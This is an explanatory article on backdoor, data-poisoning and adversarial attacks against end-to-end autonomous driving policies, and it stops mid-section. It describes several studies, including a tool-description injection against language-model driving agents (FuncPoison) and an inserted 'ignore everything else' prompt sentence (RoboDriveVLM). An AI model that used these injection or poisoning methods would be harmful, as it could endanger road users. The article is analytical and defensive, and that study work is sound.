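# Backdoor and adversarial attacks on end-to-end autonomous driving: how they work and how they are assessed

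## What end-to-end driving policies are and what it means to attack one

An end-to-end driving policy is a learned model that maps sensor data, or features computed from it, to a planned path or to control commands such as steering and throttle. Earlier self-driving cars used a chain of separate programs, each with a narrow job. Replacing that chain with one learned model changes what an attacker can target. An attacker may get a harmful output from a model that otherwise works as its developers intended by altering what the cameras pick up on the road. Tampering with the training data may also let an attacker plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen event triggers it. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks, almost always in simulation.

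### One scene through two designs

Suppose a car in the next lane cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, the vehicle controlled by the model under study. In a modular stack, perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, including the other car, with their positions, sizes and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. As the other car drifts towards the lane line, the estimated probability of a lane change rises. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, in this case slowing gently to reopen the gap, and control software converts the plan into braking and steering. Engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. If the ego vehicle brakes too late, they can check the logs to see whether the perception software missed the car, the prediction software predicted that it would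 stay in its lane, or the planning software accepted too small a gap.

In an end-to-end policy, a neural network takes in camera frames and outputs a path for the car to follow. When another car crosses into the lane, the network's internal values change and it outputs a slower path, but it need not represent "car entering this lane" in a form that a person or another program could check. Training adjusts all the parameters together to improve the final path.

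Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the specialised modules the industry first relied on become unmaintainable at scale, while fewer, larger models can learn from data what matters in a scene. But Waymo objects to a pure end-to-end design, which maps raw pixels to steering commands, because engineers would struggle to work out how the system reaches a decision.

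Some intermediate designs are trained end to end without being fully opaque. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an architecture in which training signals flow through the whole model, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which other software can check.

Driving policies also differ in what they output. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine open-source driving agents that research teams built between 2019 and 2023. Six of them output waypoints, which are points along a desired future path, and a conventional controller converts these into steering and throttle. Some agents also have hand-written rules that can override the model. A research system labelled end-to-end may therefore still have ordinary code between the network and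 the vehicle's controls.

### The policy as a function

Whatever its internal design, the policy is a function from state to action:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the model's full input at time $t$, such as camera images and the car's own speed, $a_t$ is the path or command it returns, and $\theta$ is the set of learned parameters. For instance, the planners in *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) take images from several cameras, along with the car's velocity, acceleration and rate of turn, and return a series of future positions and headings.

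Where developers train with rewards, they look for parameters that maximise the expected total

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The developers define the reward $r$, which is typically positive for progress along the route and negative for a collision or leaving the road. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less, and $T$ is the last time step.

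Imitation learning does not use a reward. Developers record human driving and train the policy to reproduce what the driver did in each state. The method is simple and does not require developers to define good driving, but it has a known weakness when several responses are reasonable. When another car cuts in, some drivers brake and others change lanes, and a model that fits the average of the two may plan something no driver would do.

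Offline reinforcement learning maximises $J$ using a fixed set of recorded driving. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed. The learned policy can in principle favour the better recorded actions instead of copying them all. However, the learning algorithm also has to estimate the value of actions that nobody took, and there is no new driving during training to correct a wrong estimate. The rewards are also part of the training data, which gives an attacker one more thing to change.

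A third design chooses a path from a fixed set of candidates. As Bouzidi and colleagues describe it, the model converts the camera images into a feature map of the scene from above, uses the map to give each candidate a learned score, and returns the path with the highest score. The set may be a small group of typical paths, as in the DiffusionDrive planner, or a large "vocabulary", as in the GTRS planners they tested, which choose among 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 paths. For the cut-in, the candidates would include braking, holding speed and swerving. Some versions score predicted collisions and lane keeping separately, but learned components compute those safety scores from the same feature map, so an attacker who distorts the map also changes the scores.

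Vision-language-action models take images and text and output actions, often with written reasoning in between. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) write such a model as $(r,\tau) = f(v,t)$, where $v$ is the visual input, $t$ the text, $r$ the reasoning (not the reward in the formula above) and $\tau$ the planned path. For the cut-in, the reasoning might be that the car should slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. A person can read this reasoning, but it may not have caused the planned path.

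These designs overlap. A planner that scores candidates may have learned its scores by imitation, and a vision-language-action model may learn first from recorded driving and then from rewards. For example, Teymoorianfard and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 had only supervised training, while Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Alpamayo is also the most thoroughly documented of the industrial systems. The current flagship, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), 32 billion of these are in a vision-language backbone and 2.3 billion are in a component that generates paths. The model takes video from several cameras, text, and the car's recent motion as input, and plans a path of 64 waypoints covering the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA trained it on roughly 115,000 hours of driving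 video. The company released the weights on 4 August 2026 under a licence that, according to NVIDIA, lets companies modify the model and redistribute it commercially.

The published Alpamayo models are teachers that run in data centres rather than in cars, according to NVIDIA's overview of the family (2026). Developers distil them by training a smaller "student" model on the teacher's outputs or internal features, and the student runs in the vehicle. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry summit that the trade publications Nikkei xTECH and Nikkei Automotive hosted on 29 September, puts the in-car version at about 2 billion parameters. It also describes an arbitration layer that chooses between the paths of a reasoning stack and a classical one. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, and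 cautions that download counts are not evidence of production use. A security weakness measured in the published model may not survive a seventeenfold reduction in size, and the student may have weaknesses of its own.

Tesla has far more cars in use. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), customers held 1.48 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which in its "Supervised" form requires an attentive driver and does not make the car autonomous. Tesla also listed an unsupervised Robotaxi service in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. That fleet is small, with 476 Robotaxis registered in Texas as of 22 September, according to TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to bring unsupervised driving to customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, but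 only to those that join the Robotaxi fleet.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla's approach as camera-only and end-to-end. The release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10* (2026) fit that description. They refer to a single "FSD neural network" that has a vision encoder and is trained partly with reinforcement learning. The notes do not specify what other software can override the network's output.

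Axios groups Wayve, a British developer, with Tesla as companies whose networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Yet Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that models trained end to end control Waymo's commercial cars, as well as Tesla's and Wayve's. Both statements hold because Waymo trains the model as a whole but keeps checkable intermediate outputs and adds a separate onboard layer that examines each proposed path. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in persuading regulators that such safeguards are necessary.

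Momenta, a Chinese company that supplies driving software to 26 carmakers by its own count, spoke at the summit that Nikkei Business covered. It is moving to a model called R7, which learns physical regularities by pretraining on large volumes of recorded driving. Learning is clearly central to that system, but this alone does not establish how many hand-written constraints remain around it. A PwC consultant told the same summit that hybrids, which use rules for safety constraints and an end-to-end model to judge the situation, had become the mainstream of development. An assessor therefore can't reliably predict from the label "end-to-end" what a given car will do with a bad model output.

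### Ordinary failures, adversarial inputs and backdoors

A driving model can fail without an attacker. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited recurring incursions of this kind when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in every market, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the encounters caused no injuries or collisions. The regulator treated the matter as a deficiency for Waymo to correct. This is an ordinary failure, in which the system handled a situation badly and will probably do so again in similar conditions.

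An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a clean model give a harmful output. Bouzidi and colleagues made small, bounded changes to the pixels of the front camera image and tested four camera-based planners, DiffusionDrive and three GTRS variants, on the NAVSIM benchmark. The changes switched the planners from a safe candidate path to an unsafe one, and between 25.8% and 50.7% of scenarios, depending on the planner, ended in an at-fault collision. The attack did not change the planners' parameters, so each planner returns its normal path when the pixels are unaltered.

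A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model before deployment that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a pattern, a phrase, an object or a vehicle movement, and the behaviour the attacker wants it to cause is called the target action. For example, an attacker might slip extra recordings into a training set in which a neighbouring car always makes the same unusual but harmless sequence of movements and the recorded response is hard braking. A policy trained on this data may handle every normal cut-in correctly and still brake hard in flowing traffic when a car performs that sequence.

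In the notation above, an adversarial input changes $s_t$ but not $\theta$, while a backdoor is built into $\theta$ and takes effect only when a particular $s_t$ occurs. A sticker on the back of a van is an adversarial patch if the attacker computed its pattern to mislead a clean model, and a trigger if the model learned from tampered data to respond to it. Enough varied driving will expose most ordinary failures, but a backdoored policy can get a normal score on the same tests because they never include the trigger.

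### How studies describe and measure an attack

A threat model is an explicit statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Wong and colleagues give a clear one. Their attacker wants the car to stop or leave its lane, and knows the parameters of the model that processes the camera images but not the rest of the driving software. The attacker can place a printed patch on a surface in a public place, but cannot adjust it afterwards or change the satellite positioning or lidar readings. A reported result means little without such a statement, because an attack that requires write access to the camera feed poses a very different risk from one that requires a printer.

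An attacker has white-box access if they know the model's parameters, and black-box access if they can only observe its behaviour. Bouzidi and colleagues deliberately assume white-box access to measure the worst case a defender should plan for. Teymoorianfard and colleagues assume black-box access to Alpamayo, with an attacker who submits altered text and observes the reasoning and path the model returns. NVIDIA's open release gives anyone white-box access to the teacher models, but not to any student model a carmaker derives from them.

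Data poisoning means changing part of the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For backdoors, the usual measure of the attacker's effort is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or added. If the attacker changed or added 50 of the 10,000 examples in the final training set, the rate is 0.5%.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success, and these definitions differ enough to make comparing rates across studies risky. Bouzidi and colleagues report a 100% success rate on all four planners, but the collision rate reached about half at most, so many of the successful attacks did not cause a crash. Teymoorianfard and colleagues use two definitions in one paper. In one setting, an attack on a scene succeeds if any of several altered texts produces the desired change. In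 the other, the model receives one randomly altered text at each step, and its output must stay off course for a sustained stretch.

That second setting is a closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what it receives next, unlike in an open-loop test. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. If a policy brakes slightly late for the cut-in, an open-loop test records a small distance between its path and the human driver's, and the next frame shows the gap that the human left. A closed-loop test shows the smaller gap that the late braking produced, and the policy has to respond to it. Errors can then accumulate into a collision, or shrink if the policy recovers on the following frames, so an open-loop result may make the policy look safer or less safe than it is.

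Much of the published evidence comes from three platforms. CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, and its Leaderboard is a public competition that gives every driving agent the same interface and measures, such as route completion and lane infractions. MetaDrive is a lighter open-source simulator that generates varied roads and traffic automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. NAVSIM is a benchmark that uses recorded real-world scenes to score planned paths on collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, progress and comfort. CARLA and MetaDrive support closed-loop tests. In the original NAVSIM, the planner commits to one short path and receives no new images in response, so the collision rates that Bouzidi and colleagues measured apply to single plans rather than whole drives.

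## Where an attacker can reach the system, from training data to the road

A developer builds a driving policy from recordings, labels, downloaded models and software libraries that many other people have handled, and the policy then drives among strangers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, groups the places an attacker can reach into data, models and inputs. These groups are connected, because training on poisoned data alters the model. The entry points differ in the access they require, how many vehicles one successful attack affects and how long the effect lasts.

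### Recordings from the fleet

*BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, describes two ways an attacker could corrupt the recorded driving data used for training. The attacker could get into the data loggers on test vehicles and add false measurements, or could corrupt an outside supplier or shared repository that provides the data. The study targeted the low-level controller, the conventional feedback algorithm that turns a plan into throttle, braking and steering, which engineers also tune on recorded data. In simulations and physical experiments, the poisoned controllers behaved normally until a trigger appeared. With adaptive cruise control, a car ahead that sped up and slowed down in a particular way caused a crash in every attempt. The same pattern caused no crashes with a clean controller. The study assumes that the attacker has already altered the data, so it does not show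 how hard it is to break into a logger.

In federated learning, each participant trains the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker needs only to be one of the participants to submit malicious changes. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used such changes to plant a triggered behaviour in a model that predicts vehicles' paths, and common defences did not stop the attack.

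### What an annotation vendor could really change

Carmakers and researchers often pay outside companies to label their data, and several security papers assume the attacker works for one of these companies. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) defend this assumption in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. They note that the public datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the labelling company Scale AI, and that BDD100K used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They conclude that a malicious annotator with access to the full training set is a realistic threat.

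The reliance on vendors is real, but Chen and colleagues' attack needs much more than a labeller's access. They add whole driving episodes in which other cars perform the trigger, replace the ego vehicle's action with the target action, and change the reward. In nuScenes, one of their own examples, annotators only draw a three-dimensional box around each object twice per second, record its category and attributes, and write short captions for scenes (*nuScenes*, 2019). The ego vehicle's position comes from lidar and odometry. In Waymo's end-to-end dataset, described by Xu, Lin and colleagues in *WOD-E2E* (2025), the path that a model learns to reproduce likewise comes from the driving log. A company that returns only boxes and captions can't change a recorded lane-keeping action into a swerve. A company that hosts the recordings and delivers the finished dataset could, but it is then acting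 as a data supplier.

Labels can still affect an end-to-end policy indirectly, and rewards are the clearest case because they don't always come from vehicle logs. The planner in *Hydra-MDP* (2024) learns from scores that a rule-based program gives to candidate paths. The program uses object boxes and maps supplied with the dataset to check, among other things, whether each path hits something or leaves the drivable area. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds rewards from the same kind of score. If someone deleted the box around a parked van in a training scene, the program would detect no collision on a path through the van, and the planner would learn to score that path as safe. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker would have to delete boxes consistently in scenes that contain the trigger. Both papers are about driving performance, so this attack is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

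Vision-language-action models create another route for attackers because people write some of the reasoning these models learn from. For NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), labellers picked a driving decision from a fixed list, marked what caused it and wrote a short explanation, but left the recorded path unchanged. They also removed clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving. A dishonest labeller could teach the model false explanations, though it is an open question whether the planned path would follow them. Later reinforcement learning rewards agreement between reasoning and path, so it could change either one to match the other. A second annotator checked every human label, and auditors re-examined 10% to 20% of them. But people verified only about a tenth of the data. External vision-language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest, so a model provider may have more influence over the explanations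 than any other supplier.

Human raters and reviewers also affect how developers judge a policy. Xu and colleagues had experts score three candidate paths from 0 to 10 at chosen moments in the validation and test sets. Reviewers also kept about 30% of the clips that an automatic search had flagged as rare and difficult. An attacker in either job could more easily hide a policy's flaws than cause them, unless a developer reused the ratings as training rewards.

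The vendor assumption fits a modular stack better, because a prediction module learns to forecast the paths of other vehicles, and those paths come from object labels. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) reports backdoors in such predictors. For an end-to-end policy, the attack by Chen and colleagues requires someone who can rewrite the recordings themselves.

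### Datasets, pretrained weights, distillation and updates

An attacker who can edit the training images may not need to change actions or rewards. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, poisoned the data used to fine-tune a world model, which predicts how the view from a car's front camera will develop. A separate planner uses the world model's internal features to choose a path. In a small share of clips, the team added a delivery rider to only the earlier frames, so the world model learned to predict that the rider would vanish.

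They ran open-loop tests of the open models VaViM and VaVAM on front-camera recordings from nuScenes. With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the world model erased the rider and the planner kept going in 86.2% of triggered samples, compared with 12.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The planner had trained only on clean driving, but it inherited the fault from the world model, whose parameters stayed fixed. A company that downloads a compromised world model and trains its own planner on trusted data could have the same problem.

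*BadDreamer* fits a wider pattern reported in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents: backdoors in pretrained models can persist when developers adapt the models and can carry over to other tasks. The survey lists model hubs, dataset hubs and update mechanisms among the delivery channels. One altered checkpoint could reach several companies. How much data an attacker must change is less certain. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing 0.01% of examples was enough to poison a web-scale dataset. That figure doesn't transfer directly to driving, where developers collect and filter much of their own data. Shuai and colleagues used poisoning rates of 2.5% and 5%, and Chen and colleagues used 10% or more.

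In distillation, the in-car student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, so a developer who starts from an altered copy of an open teacher can pass a backdoor to the student. This probably happens only if the trigger, or something close to it, appears in the scenes used for distillation, because on other scenes the altered teacher behaves like a clean one. The teacher can also be a rule-based simulator. In *Drive-JEPA* (2026), such a simulator picks high-scoring paths from a set of 8,192 for the planner to learn from, so an error planted in the simulator or its maps could make it pick the wrong ones.

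An attacker who controls the update system could skip poisoning and replace the model in every car that installs the update. The same access would let them replace the braking software, so this risk is no greater for learned models than for other vehicle software.

### Sensors, scenery, other vehicles and text

Once the car is on the road, an attacker can reach the system through its inputs. The pixel changes that Bouzidi and colleagues tested require write access to the camera feed, but an attacker can interfere with lidar from outside by shining a laser at it. A printed patch or sign requires no electronic access. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed readable signs to a real robotic vehicle with a vision-language model, with a success rate of up to 87%. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti on building walls to trigger a planted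 behaviour.

The movements of nearby cars can do the same, as in the attacks by Chen and colleagues and in *BADControl*. These attacks need a driver in the right place at the right time, and someone must already have planted the backdoor.

Models that accept text give attackers more ways in. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) lists compromised cloud services and infotainment systems, manipulated voice commands, and third-party navigation apps as possible routes. In its test, which assumed that the attacker could already write into the model's prompt, one inserted sentence told the model to ignore everything else and reply with a nonsense word. The driving output collapsed. This is a serious failure, but other software can detect an invalid reply more easily than a plausible but dangerous path. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a harder-to-notice attack on models that write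 control code. The attacker corrupts the worked examples in the prompt so that, when a dog is in view, an instruction to stop in front of a bus makes the vehicle accelerate.

### FuncPoison and the tools an agent calls

Some research systems divide driving among several language models, known as agents, that pass text to one another. The agents get information about the road by calling functions from a shared library, such as a function that returns the position of the vehicle ahead. An agent chooses a function by reading a short description of each. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) attacks that choice. The attacker can edit the library, for instance through a compromised outside repository, but has no access to the models' parameters or instructions.

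The attacker adds a function whose description imitates the format of a finished function call. Language models tend to continue such patterns, so the agent calls the malicious function, which can return a false report that there are no obstacles. Later agents receive the report as an ordinary result and use it to plan.

Long and Li tested the idea on two systems. In AgentDriver, a perception agent calls the functions, and memory, reasoning and planning agents use what it returns. Long and Li split AgentThink, originally a single vision-language model, into alternating reasoning and function-calling agents, so their result applies to the modified version. In AgentDriver, the agent called a function with a normal description 18.3% of the time. Misleading wording raised this to 34.5%, and the imitation call format raised it much further, to 98%.

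The driving tests were open-loop and used nuScenes recordings. AgentDriver's planned path was on average 1.46 metres from the human driver's without an attack and 10.52 metres with one. The collision rate rose from 0.25% to 4.58%. Long and Li count an attack as successful if the planned path hits something or strays from the human path by more than a set distance. With a 3-metre limit, the success rate was 86.3%, but 15.5% of plans met the same definition without an attack. A 6-metre limit gives a cleaner comparison, with rates of 82.3% under attack and 2.5% without. For AgentThink, the rates at that limit were 79.5% and 2.4%. Most successful attacks produced paths that strayed far from the human driver's but did not hit anything in the recording.

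Eight defences made little difference. The best, an added instruction restricting the model's behaviour, lowered the 86.3% to 78.7%. All eight work on the text or memory that the agents receive, and none checks who wrote a library entry. But reviewing changes and verifying signatures are ordinary protections against tampered software, and Long and Li call for checks on where functions come from. *FuncPoison* changes no training data and needs no trigger, so it resembles a software supply-chain attack more than a backdoor. A policy that plans from camera images without calling tools does not have this entry point.

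### The entry points compared

In the table, "shown" means that a study produced the effect on a driving model or part of a driving stack, not that anyone broke into a company to do it.

| Entry point | Access needed | Vehicles one success affects | Persistence | Shown on a driving system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet data collection | Data loggers, or a place in federated training | All that run the resulting model | Until the developer retrains on clean data | Yes, on controllers (Burbano and colleagues, *BADControl*) and path prediction (Garg and colleagues) |
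| Outside annotation | Labels, ratings or written reasoning | All that run the resulting model | Until someone corrects the labels and retrains | Not with labels alone; Chen and colleagues also changed actions and rewards |
| Public datasets and open weights | A dataset or checkpoint that developers download | Possibly several companies' fleets | Can survive further training | In part: a clean planner on a poisoned world model, open-loop (Shuai and colleagues) |
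| Fine-tuning and distillation | Fine-tuning data, or the teacher model | All that run the resulting model | Until retraining from a clean model | Fine-tuning yes, open-loop (Shuai and colleagues); distillation not in these studies |
| Software updates | The developer's build or update system | All that install the update | Until a clean update replaces it | Not in these studies |
| Sensors | The camera feed, or equipment aimed at a sensor | Usually one | While the interference lasts | Yes, in NAVSIM (Bouzidi and colleagues) |
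| Visible scene | A printer and a surface in view | Each susceptible vehicle that passes | Until someone removes the object | Yes, on a robotic vehicle (Burbano and colleagues, *CHAI*) |
| Other vehicles | A car nearby, plus an earlier backdoor | Those close by | The manoeuvre is brief; the backdoor remains | Yes, closed-loop in MetaDrive (Chen and colleagues) |
| Text inputs | An app, voice channel or cloud service | One, or many through a shared service | While the text stays in the input | Yes, on driving language models (*RoboDriveVLM*; Teymoorianfard and colleagues) |
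| Tools an agent calls | The function library | All that use the library | Until someone removes the entry | Yes, open-loop on nuScenes (Long and Li) |

To affect a whole fleet, an attacker usually needs access to a developer's or supplier's systems, but anyone can put a printed pattern by the road to try to affect passing cars. A backdoor attack combines the two, because an attacker who has tampered with the training data once can later trigger the planted behaviour from the roadside without touching the car's software again.

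### What end-to-end learning changes

An end-to-end policy gives a defender less to inspect. In the *BadDreamer* pipeline, an engineer who decoded the world model's predicted video could see the rider disappear, but only if they ran a scene with the rider in it. A policy that returned only a path would not reveal this. However, Xu and colleagues note that end-to-end training reduces the need for human labels of intermediate concepts, which leaves a dishonest annotator less to corrupt.

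Every car in a fleet may run the same weights, so one planted behaviour reaches all of them. The same is true of the perception network in a modular stack. However, a corrupted end-to-end policy determines the car's path directly, whereas a corrupted object detector influences it only through the list of objects it passes on.

An end-to-end policy's behaviour can also depend on far more of the scene than a modular planner's. A modular planner receives objects, positions and lane lines, which don't include a mural on a wall, but an end-to-end policy can learn to respond to the mural. Any planner, however, has to receive vehicle movements. The driving agents that Chen and colleagues attacked in MetaDrive received features describing the ego vehicle and its surroundings from the simulator, not raw sensor data, so the result is a warning for modular planners as well.

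A modular stack has more interfaces, and researchers have attacked all of its main parts. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences. More than 86% concerned perception, at most 6.2% concerned end-to-end driving, and none dealt with prediction or planning. These shares reflect where researchers had looked. At the time, industry used modular designs almost exclusively, partly because engineers could write safety rules into them. The small number of attacks on end-to-end systems is therefore not evidence that those systems were robust. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) later found physical objects that made planning software drive far too cautiously, and the prediction and control attacks described above followed.

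An error in one module causes a crash only if it gets through the other modules, so more interfaces do not necessarily mean more crashes. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from 9,748 search results and kept only 21 papers on attacks that cause failures of the whole vehicle. They warn that fooling a model often does not cause such a failure. A modular stack has more places to attack than an end-to-end policy, but also more places to catch the error.

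Hybrid designs have the weaknesses of both learned and conventional systems. A policy that outputs waypoints still relies on a conventional controller, the kind of component that Burbano and colleagues backdoored in *BADControl*.

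## Misleading a clean driving model through its cameras and language inputs

Researchers have changed the output of clean driving models, meaning models that nobody had tampered with, by making changes to camera images that a person would hardly notice, putting computed patterns on simulated cars and billboards, and adding typing errors to the text that a vision-language-action model reads. It is less clear how often these attacks would cause a crash, partly because several studies count any worsening, or any change of wording, as a success.

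### How a small image change swaps one path for another

The planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked each return the candidate path with the highest learned score. No later step checks that path against the positions of other cars or the limits of the vehicle, so an attacker only has to change which path scores highest.

Suppose a van has stopped ahead and two candidate paths lead the ranking. The scores below are invented for illustration.

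| Candidate path | Score on the original image | Score on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Brake behind the van | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Hold speed | 6.8 | 7.0 |

Each score has moved by less than 3%, but the planner now returns a path that runs into the van. A planner that picks a path from a list can jump to a completely different manoeuvre after a small disturbance, whereas a model that computes one path directly might shift its path only slightly.

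The gap between the two scores is called the margin, $m$, and is 0.3 on the original image. Let $\Delta Z$ be the change in the feature map, and suppose that a change of this size can move any score by at most $L\lVert\Delta Z\rVert$. The attacker gains most if the safe path's score falls by that amount and the unsafe path's score rises by it, so a swap is possible only if

$$2L\,\lVert\Delta Z\rVert > m$$

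This condition is necessary for a swap, though Bouzidi and colleagues present it as sufficient. $L$ only limits how far the scores can move, so the inequality can rule out a swap when the change is too small but can't guarantee one when the change is larger. Whether a real image change moves the scores past the margin has to be tested by experiment.

The DERAIL attack searches for a small change to the camera image that makes the model choose a different path. With access to the model's parameters, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the scores the model gives to candidate paths, then adjust all the pixels together in small steps, up to a fixed limit. In the main tests, the limit was about 3% of the brightness range, and the attack changed only the front camera's image. The model normally picks the path with the top score, but that all-or-nothing choice doesn't show which pixel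 adjustments would help, so during the search DERAIL replaces it with a weighted average of the candidate paths. The search favours paths that go fast and straight ahead, drift to one side or change speed abruptly.

The attacker's objective matters as much as the size of the change. Bouzidi and colleagues also tried changes of the same size that distorted the image encoder's features as much as possible, without regard to the resulting path. These raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate only from 0.99% to 1.02%. DP-Attacker, an older method that increases the error the model was trained to reduce, raised it to 21.01%, and DERAIL raised it to 38.42%. On the GTRS-Dense planner, DP-Attacker caused no more collisions than clean images did. A developer who tests a planner only with generic image noise could therefore wrongly conclude that it is robust.

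### Collision rates under pixel changes and simulated patches

DERAIL has two versions: one changes pixels across the whole front image, computing a new change for each scene, and the other places a visible patch on a nearby vehicle. Bouzidi and colleagues tested both on half of the test recordings in NAVSIM, with camera images and the car's own motion as inputs. The table gives the share of planned paths that ended in an at-fault collision.

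| Planner | Clean, pixel test | Pixel changes | Clean, patch test | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.99% | 38.42% | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.28% | 50.65% | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.51% | 45.04% | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.90% | 25.82% | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% |

The clean rates differ between the two tests, probably because the patch test kept only scenes with a suitable vehicle close ahead. The paper's conclusion gives collision rates of 25.8% to 60.4% under pixel changes, but the highest rate in its results table is 50.65%. The 60.4% figure matches the rate at which GTRS-DP's paths left the drivable area, which rose from 3.51% to 60.38%.

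GTRS-Dense has the largest set of candidate paths and had the fewest collisions under pixel changes, while GTRS-DP has the smallest set of the three GTRS planners and had the most collisions. These results do not fit the argument by Bouzidi and colleagues that a larger set is more exposed because more unsafe paths will have scores close to that of the chosen path. The number of scores may matter more than the number of paths, since GTRS-Dense combines separate scores for collisions, lane keeping and other safety measures, whereas GTRS-DP relies on a single score learned by imitation. But GTRS-Aug also uses several safety scores and did almost as badly as GTRS-DP. Although GTRS-Dense had the fewest collisions, the share of its paths with uncomfortably harsh movements rose from 0.88% to 43.25%.

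The patches degraded driving much less than the pixel changes did. A pixel attack can tailor its change to each scene, while a single patch has to work from many angles and distances. On GTRS-DP, the DERAIL patch raised the collision rate by little more than one percentage point.

Even these smaller effects were measured under conditions that favoured the attack. The team used software to paste the patch onto the recorded image of the nearest suitable vehicle, placing it with the dataset's object labels, and did not print any patches. According to the paper's appendix, the team computed a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on that same drive. The results do not show how well a patch would work on a street the attacker had not recorded, or after a printer, the weather and a real camera had altered its colours.

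The most useful control in the study is the random patch, a meaningless texture that had almost no effect on collisions, as the table shows. Yet by the study's definition it "succeeded" against DiffusionDrive in 45% of cases, compared with 69% for the DERAIL patch. Against GTRS-Aug the rates were 48% and 51%, although the DERAIL patch caused more than three times as many collisions. The study counts any fall in the overall driving score as a success, however small, so a meaningless change that moves scores up or down at random will succeed about half the time.

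The percentages reported for this test all correspond to whole numbers out of 67, so the unit is probably a recorded drive rather than a single scene. In a separate test on one drive, even the random patch had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, while the collision rate stayed at 16.67% and the driving score at 0.82. DERAIL's headline success rate of 100% under pixel changes uses the same definition, and only the collision rates indicate how serious the effect was.

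The pixel attack is also too slow to alter a live video feed frame by frame, because computing a change took one to two seconds per image. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore also tried a single pattern, computed in advance and added to every front-camera image. In this smaller test, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 0.87% on clean images, 34.74% with the fixed pattern and 44.29% with a new change for each image. For GTRS-Dense, the rates were 11.12%, 15.24% and 37.27%. An attacker who can write to DiffusionDrive's camera feed could therefore cause most of the added collisions without computing a new change for each image.

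The choice of camera mattered less for DiffusionDrive than for the other planners. Changing only the left camera's image gave it a collision rate of 41.17%, nearly as high as changing only the front camera's. GTRS-DP collided in 14.72% of cases with clean images, 25.44% with the left image changed, and 54.05% with the front image changed. Protecting only the front camera would therefore leave DiffusionDrive almost as exposed as protecting none.

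### Blur, interference and ghost objects in a closed loop

NAVSIM scores one short plan at a time, so it cannot show whether a car would recover on the next frame. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on two open-source driving agents, TransFuser and InterFuser. Both agents combine cameras with other sensors, but the attacks affected only the cameras. The attacker could not see the agents' parameters or send them test queries, so the attacks were not tailored to either agent.

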